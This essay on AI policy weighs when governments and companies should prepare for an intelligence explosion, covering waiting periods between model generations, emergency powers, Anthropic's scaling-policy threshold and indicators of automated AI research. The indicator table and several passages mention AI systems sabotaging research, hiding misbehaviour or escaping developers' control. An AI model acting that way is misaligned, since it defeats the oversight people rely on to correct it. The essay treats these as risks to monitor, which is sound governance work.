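Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition, and should therefore concentrate on early arrival. It thinks donors probably don't meet it, because new projects can use only a limited amount of money in a year or two, so donors should think more about dates around 2035. The distinction is sensible, but the percentages are weak evidence. The two researchers' estimates of the value of the future differ by a factor of three to five, and they admit they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

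Probability can also outweigh leverage. If a researcher has 1.5 times as much leverage in the early scenario but thinks the later one is twice as likely, the later scenario deserves more of the researcher's attention.

A group has an advantage over one person because it can divide its efforts between scenarios. Suppose an organisation has 100 researchers, and each doubling of the number who work on a scenario adds the same benefit. It should then divide them in proportion to each scenario's probability times its leverage. With a 20% chance of early arrival and equal leverage, 20 people should prepare for early arrival. If leverage is three times as high in the early scenario, the number rises to 43. Even if one scenario were much more likely, assigning everyone to it would be a mistake.

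One person usually can't split a career between a doctorate and an emergency, so it makes more sense to look at what everyone else is doing and fill a gap. If 60 of the 100 researchers already prepare for early arrival when only 43 should, the next one should do slower work, even if early arrival seems alarming. Ord suspects that people who specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are close to betting on early arrival, while governments and most academics do too little to prepare for it. He admits it is hard to know how everyone divides their time.

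The conflict between fast and slow research may also be smaller than it looks. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research programme could be useful if AI arrives early, because people could ask AI systems to finish it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This supports writing down promising ideas early. The argument applies less to institutions, because even an AI that could finish a proof overnight couldn't replace the years a new agency needs to earn public trust.

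### What can wait?

Waiting is valuable when new information will arrive in time to use it. It can also avoid wasted effort. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, if AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, extra searching by hand today helps only until then. They would leave some distant problems, such as controlling nanotechnology, mostly for later, when better AI can help.

Other opportunities disappear over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major international agreement on outer space remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that countries write soon could still apply when AI makes it possible to mine asteroids. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for irresponsible ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. It is also easier to agree on a fair division of power while nobody knows who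 will end up with it.

The loss table shows how reliable a warning would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose planners follow the gradual plan and switch if they see clear signs of a singularity. They lose 40 if the signs come early enough, as they would have under the singularity plan, and 100 if the signs come too late. With a 20% chance of a singularity, and ignoring false alarms, waiting beats the hedge only if a singularity would give timely warning more than 60% of the time. Warning might come in time that often for a measure that takes a day to put in place, but almost certainly not for a treaty that takes five years to negotiate, because the signs of an intelligence explosion may appear only months before its main effects. Ord warns more generally that people who wait for certainty will have only crude responses left.

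It also matters whether a step can be undone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to make an intelligence explosion more manageable, one of which is to start it earlier. If researchers found better algorithms now, software would have less room to improve later, and the fastest period might be slower. Someone who wants a pause would try to delay the explosion instead. If the case for speeding up proves wrong, nobody can undo the discovery of the new algorithms, whereas a government can end a pause. When the arguments are evenly balanced, this difference favours the pause. But a pause isn't fully reversible either, because a country that stops alone may permanently lose its lead to one that doesn't.

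### Do tiny chances of enormous stakes decide everything?

Expected loss can give absurd results when the stakes are huge. If the gradual plan lost 100 million in a singularity instead of 100, the hedge would be better at any probability above about 3 in 100 million. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then claim every budget, however weak the evidence, and people with opposite stories could claim the same money.

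Thorstad says that belief in a singularity has helped shift charitable giving from causes such as global health to preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. If the belief is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who are poor or ill today. He adds that if the danger is distant, later generations may deal with it better, because they will probably be richer and know more, and because safety methods designed for today's AI may not work on the systems that replace it.

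The best reply is that the probabilities here are not tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century, and think it may well begin within a decade. Even if a sceptic puts the chance of a singularity by 2040 at 5%, people routinely insure against risks of that size. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. With ordinary probabilities and moderate downsides, the case for preparing doesn't depend on astronomical stakes.

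This answers the objection better for governments than for individual donors. A donor also has to consider how likely a gift is to make a difference. If a singularity has a 20% chance of happening, and the gift has a one-in-a-million chance of changing how it turns out, the combined chance is one in five million. The gift could still be worthwhile, but the argument for it again relies on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. A donor could therefore reasonably keep giving to global health while urging governments, which have far more influence over the outcome, to prepare for a singularity.

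## Which measures make sense in every scenario, and which should wait for a signal?

Some preparations for a singularity would be worth making even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Others help only if a singularity is near, and a few would do serious damage if the forecast behind them proved wrong. The table sorts eight proposals this way. Most come from Chan and colleagues, who recommend that governments prioritize finding out how far AI companies have automated their own research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

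| Group | Proposal | If a singularity comes | If none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in every scenario | Reports on how far companies have automated AI research | Early warning | Shows whether an acceleration is fading, at low cost |
| Useful in every scenario | Faster software repairs and better medical countermeasures | Fewer ways for AI to cause mass harm | Protection against today's hackers and natural epidemics |
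| Useful in every scenario | Emergency plans, and limits on how governments use AI | Officials can act quickly and within the law | Some staff time |
| Costly unless a singularity is near | A wait before companies use each new model for research | A slower feedback loop | Later benefits and a smaller lead over rivals |
| Costly unless a singularity is near | Isolated data centres for automated research | AI finds it harder to escape control | Slower, more expensive research |
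| Harmful if the forecast is wrong | Open-ended emergency powers over AI companies | Fast action | A way to favour political allies, which may become permanent |
| Harmful if the forecast is wrong | A merger of the leading AI projects | Less pressure to cut corners | Concentrated power with little danger to justify it |
| Harmful if the forecast is wrong | Threats against other countries' AI projects | Possibly fewer reckless projects | A risk of war over ordinary software |

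### What would help even if progress stopped

Faster software repair is useful even if AI progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. The company reports that its programme for finding software flaws has already moved the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to fixing them. Paying people to update old systems would therefore reduce the harm that existing models can do.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put measures like this at the centre of their policy advice. They argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with harms that nobody can predict in detail, and against nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. For example, a model drafting an email has no information about whether its user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters that catch scams than on models that refuse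 to write them. They add that nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, and that it makes everyone depend on a few companies, so one failure can hurt everybody.

Societies usually build resilience by learning from small failures, and an intelligence explosion might not leave time for that. Email filters do nothing about an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. Fast change is therefore a reason to start Narayanan and Kapoor's measures sooner and not to rely on them alone.

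In their joint statement of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial. They also agreed that governments need the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The two groups have very different expectations of the next few years, so their agreement is good evidence that these measures don't depend on one forecast, though it doesn't settle how intrusive the measures should be.

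Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as the United States has resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Companies can object that reports would expose trade secrets, and news that one company had sped up could make its rivals hurry. The paper therefore suggests that companies report sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps with governments publishing only industry totals. Limiting the strictest rules to companies at the frontier would also spare small firms.

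Governments could misuse advanced AI. Chan and colleagues therefore want the public to know what instructions and values governments' AI systems follow. They also want citizens to have AI tools good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses. These protections would be worth having even if AI never got much better at research.

### Slowing the feedback loop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

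A required wait between generations of AI slows development by a larger factor when each generation takes less time to build. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each generation with the help of the last, and must wait 75 days before using the new one. Each round then takes 165 days, or 1.8 times as long as without the rule. If AI had cut the building time to 30 days, each round would take 105 days, or 3.5 times as long as without the rule. These figures overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

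Lifland (2026) gives a more detailed estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. If the 60–90 day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay AI able to automate all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide ranges, from a model in which AI greatly speeds up research.

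The same delay would postpone AI's benefits. Suppose that AI able to do most office work would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A four-month delay would then lead to about 330,000 more deaths. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by a third of a percentage point. That might be easy during an intelligence explosion, but if progress were steady, there might be no such risk to reduce.

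Amodei wants to slow down but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as competition allowed. A pause is much harder to justify if the chance of a singularity is 5% than if it is 50%, because pausing means giving up benefits in every scenario.

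### Powers that could outlast the emergency

Emergency powers can do harm even if the officials who ask for them are sincere. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Amodei would let the government stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or from training or using them internally, but only through a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports such a power, though he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

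Lifland is probably right that procedure can't remove the need for judgement, but procedure can limit the damage from a bad judgement. A law could apply the same test to every company above a published level of capability, require written reasons and allow appeals to a court. It could also make every order expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. A false alarm would then delay progress by three months, whereas an order with no end date could stay in force long after the fear behind it had passed.

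Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Its main harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies, and concentrating control of AI in one project could increase these harms.

Similar problems arise between countries. Chan and colleagues want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from a dangerous expansion of automated AI research. But a country that expects such threats might strike first, and if no intelligence explosion were coming, both sides would have risked a war for nothing. Sharing information about incidents is much safer. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline would be useful even if AI progressed slowly.

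Wrongly assuming that change will be slow can also do harm. If a legislature banned new AI rules for ten years because nothing seemed urgent, the government could not respond to a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

### Does the warning come early enough?

Waiting for a signal before using a costly measure makes sense only if the warning time is longer than the preparation time. Preparation includes noticing the signal, checking it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

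Suppose the main effects of an intelligence explosion come 12 months after its first measurable sign. Companies report every three months, auditors need a month to check the reports, and the government needs another month to decide. If the sign appears just after a report, five months pass before the decision, which leaves seven. That is long enough to bring an existing waiting-period rule into force, but not to write a new one. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. If the effects came only four months after the first sign, even a government with a law ready would decide too late. Monthly reports would save two months, leaving it one month to act.

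Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. A government can do the slow work now by passing a law, hiring inspectors and testing how to halt particular research jobs in a data centre. The more burdensome measures, such as a waiting period, begin only if the signal comes. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave very little time for the slow work. If they are wrong, the country will have an unused law and some trained inspectors.

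A signal also has to match the measure it triggers. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Evidence of automation is enough to justify closer supervision inside companies, but a costly speed limit should depend more on evidence that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

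### Which indicators could serve as signals?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators. Several track the "oversight gap", their term for the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The table shows seven of the indicators.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for each research activity | Much more of it runs AI researchers | Shows use, not results |
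| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises while staff numbers stay flat or fall | Changes in chip prices also affect it |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on checking while AI produces more work | Time-tracking can invade privacy |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | AI decides with little human review | Relies on staff's own accounts |
| Defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it | More defects get past reviewers | Takes a lot of work to track |
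| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More frequent or more serious attempts | Misses attempts that nobody detects |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | It falls much faster than before | Results depend on the chosen tests |

No single row is enough to judge whether human oversight is adequate. It might still be adequate if AI took over more major decisions while its work contained fewer defects, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues say there would be serious cause for concern if defects rose at the same time. They suggest that governments confidentially collect the figures on compute, spending, major decisions and sabotage, while outside researchers estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

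The indicators still need trigger values. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published several measures of productivity and oversight without proposing a level at which any of them would lead to limits. A government could publish provisional levels and revise them each year. Otherwise, officials would have to agree on the levels during an emergency.

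Current disclosure rules don't provide the necessary data. Chan and colleagues considered California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concluded that the rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but each company largely decides what to measure.

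Chan and colleagues also want figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A company could give these figures to a regulator without revealing any of its methods.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has already tried to use acceleration as a signal. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than more compute or other inputs.

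Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor overall. In early November, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

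Much of this disagreement comes from the threshold itself. METR's estimate of the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3, is too uncertain to establish a doubling or rule one out. The result therefore depends on whether METR must prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold or Anthropic must prove that it hasn't, and Cotra's summary of the threshold does not specify which.

Anthropic had already clarified the definition in April, after readers questioned its wording. Clearer wording helps, but it can't make up for such an imprecise measurement of "twice as fast". A better rule would treat the line as crossed once outside evaluators can no longer rule out that it has been, and would attach milder measures to lower levels. For instance, a speed-up of 1.5 could trigger monthly outside reviews, and a speed-up of two could trigger a waiting period.

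The case also shows the limits of self-assessment. Anthropic judged its own models first and left an important doubt out of the public version of its assessment. From the evidence in the February report alone, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was low, so the problem lay more in the company's arguments than in its overall conclusions.

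A warning also has to come early enough to act on. METR published its doubt about the July models 16 weeks after 15 July. If there were only a year between the first sign and the main effects, that delay would use up almost a third of the available time. To avoid such a delay, outside evaluators would have to review the evidence while a company was still deciding whether to use a new model for research.

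On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

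Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of its length, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the acceleration would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop and applies to every new model.

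Days of delay don't measure everything Anthropic did. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model, which might matter far more than three days of delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But a six-week delay to one company's training run does very little to slow AI progress.

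Competition makes it hard for one company to do much more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* describes a move away from "hard commitments", and notes that earlier versions had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers were not following similar ones. That exception weakens the promise most under intense competition, when a pause would also matter most.

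Amodei replies that good practices spread because companies compete for recruits who care about them. Rivals may copy the use of outside evaluators, which slows a company down very little, but they have much less reason to copy a delay of several months. A law that bound every American developer would remove that problem within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. The United States could not wait much longer than that and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.
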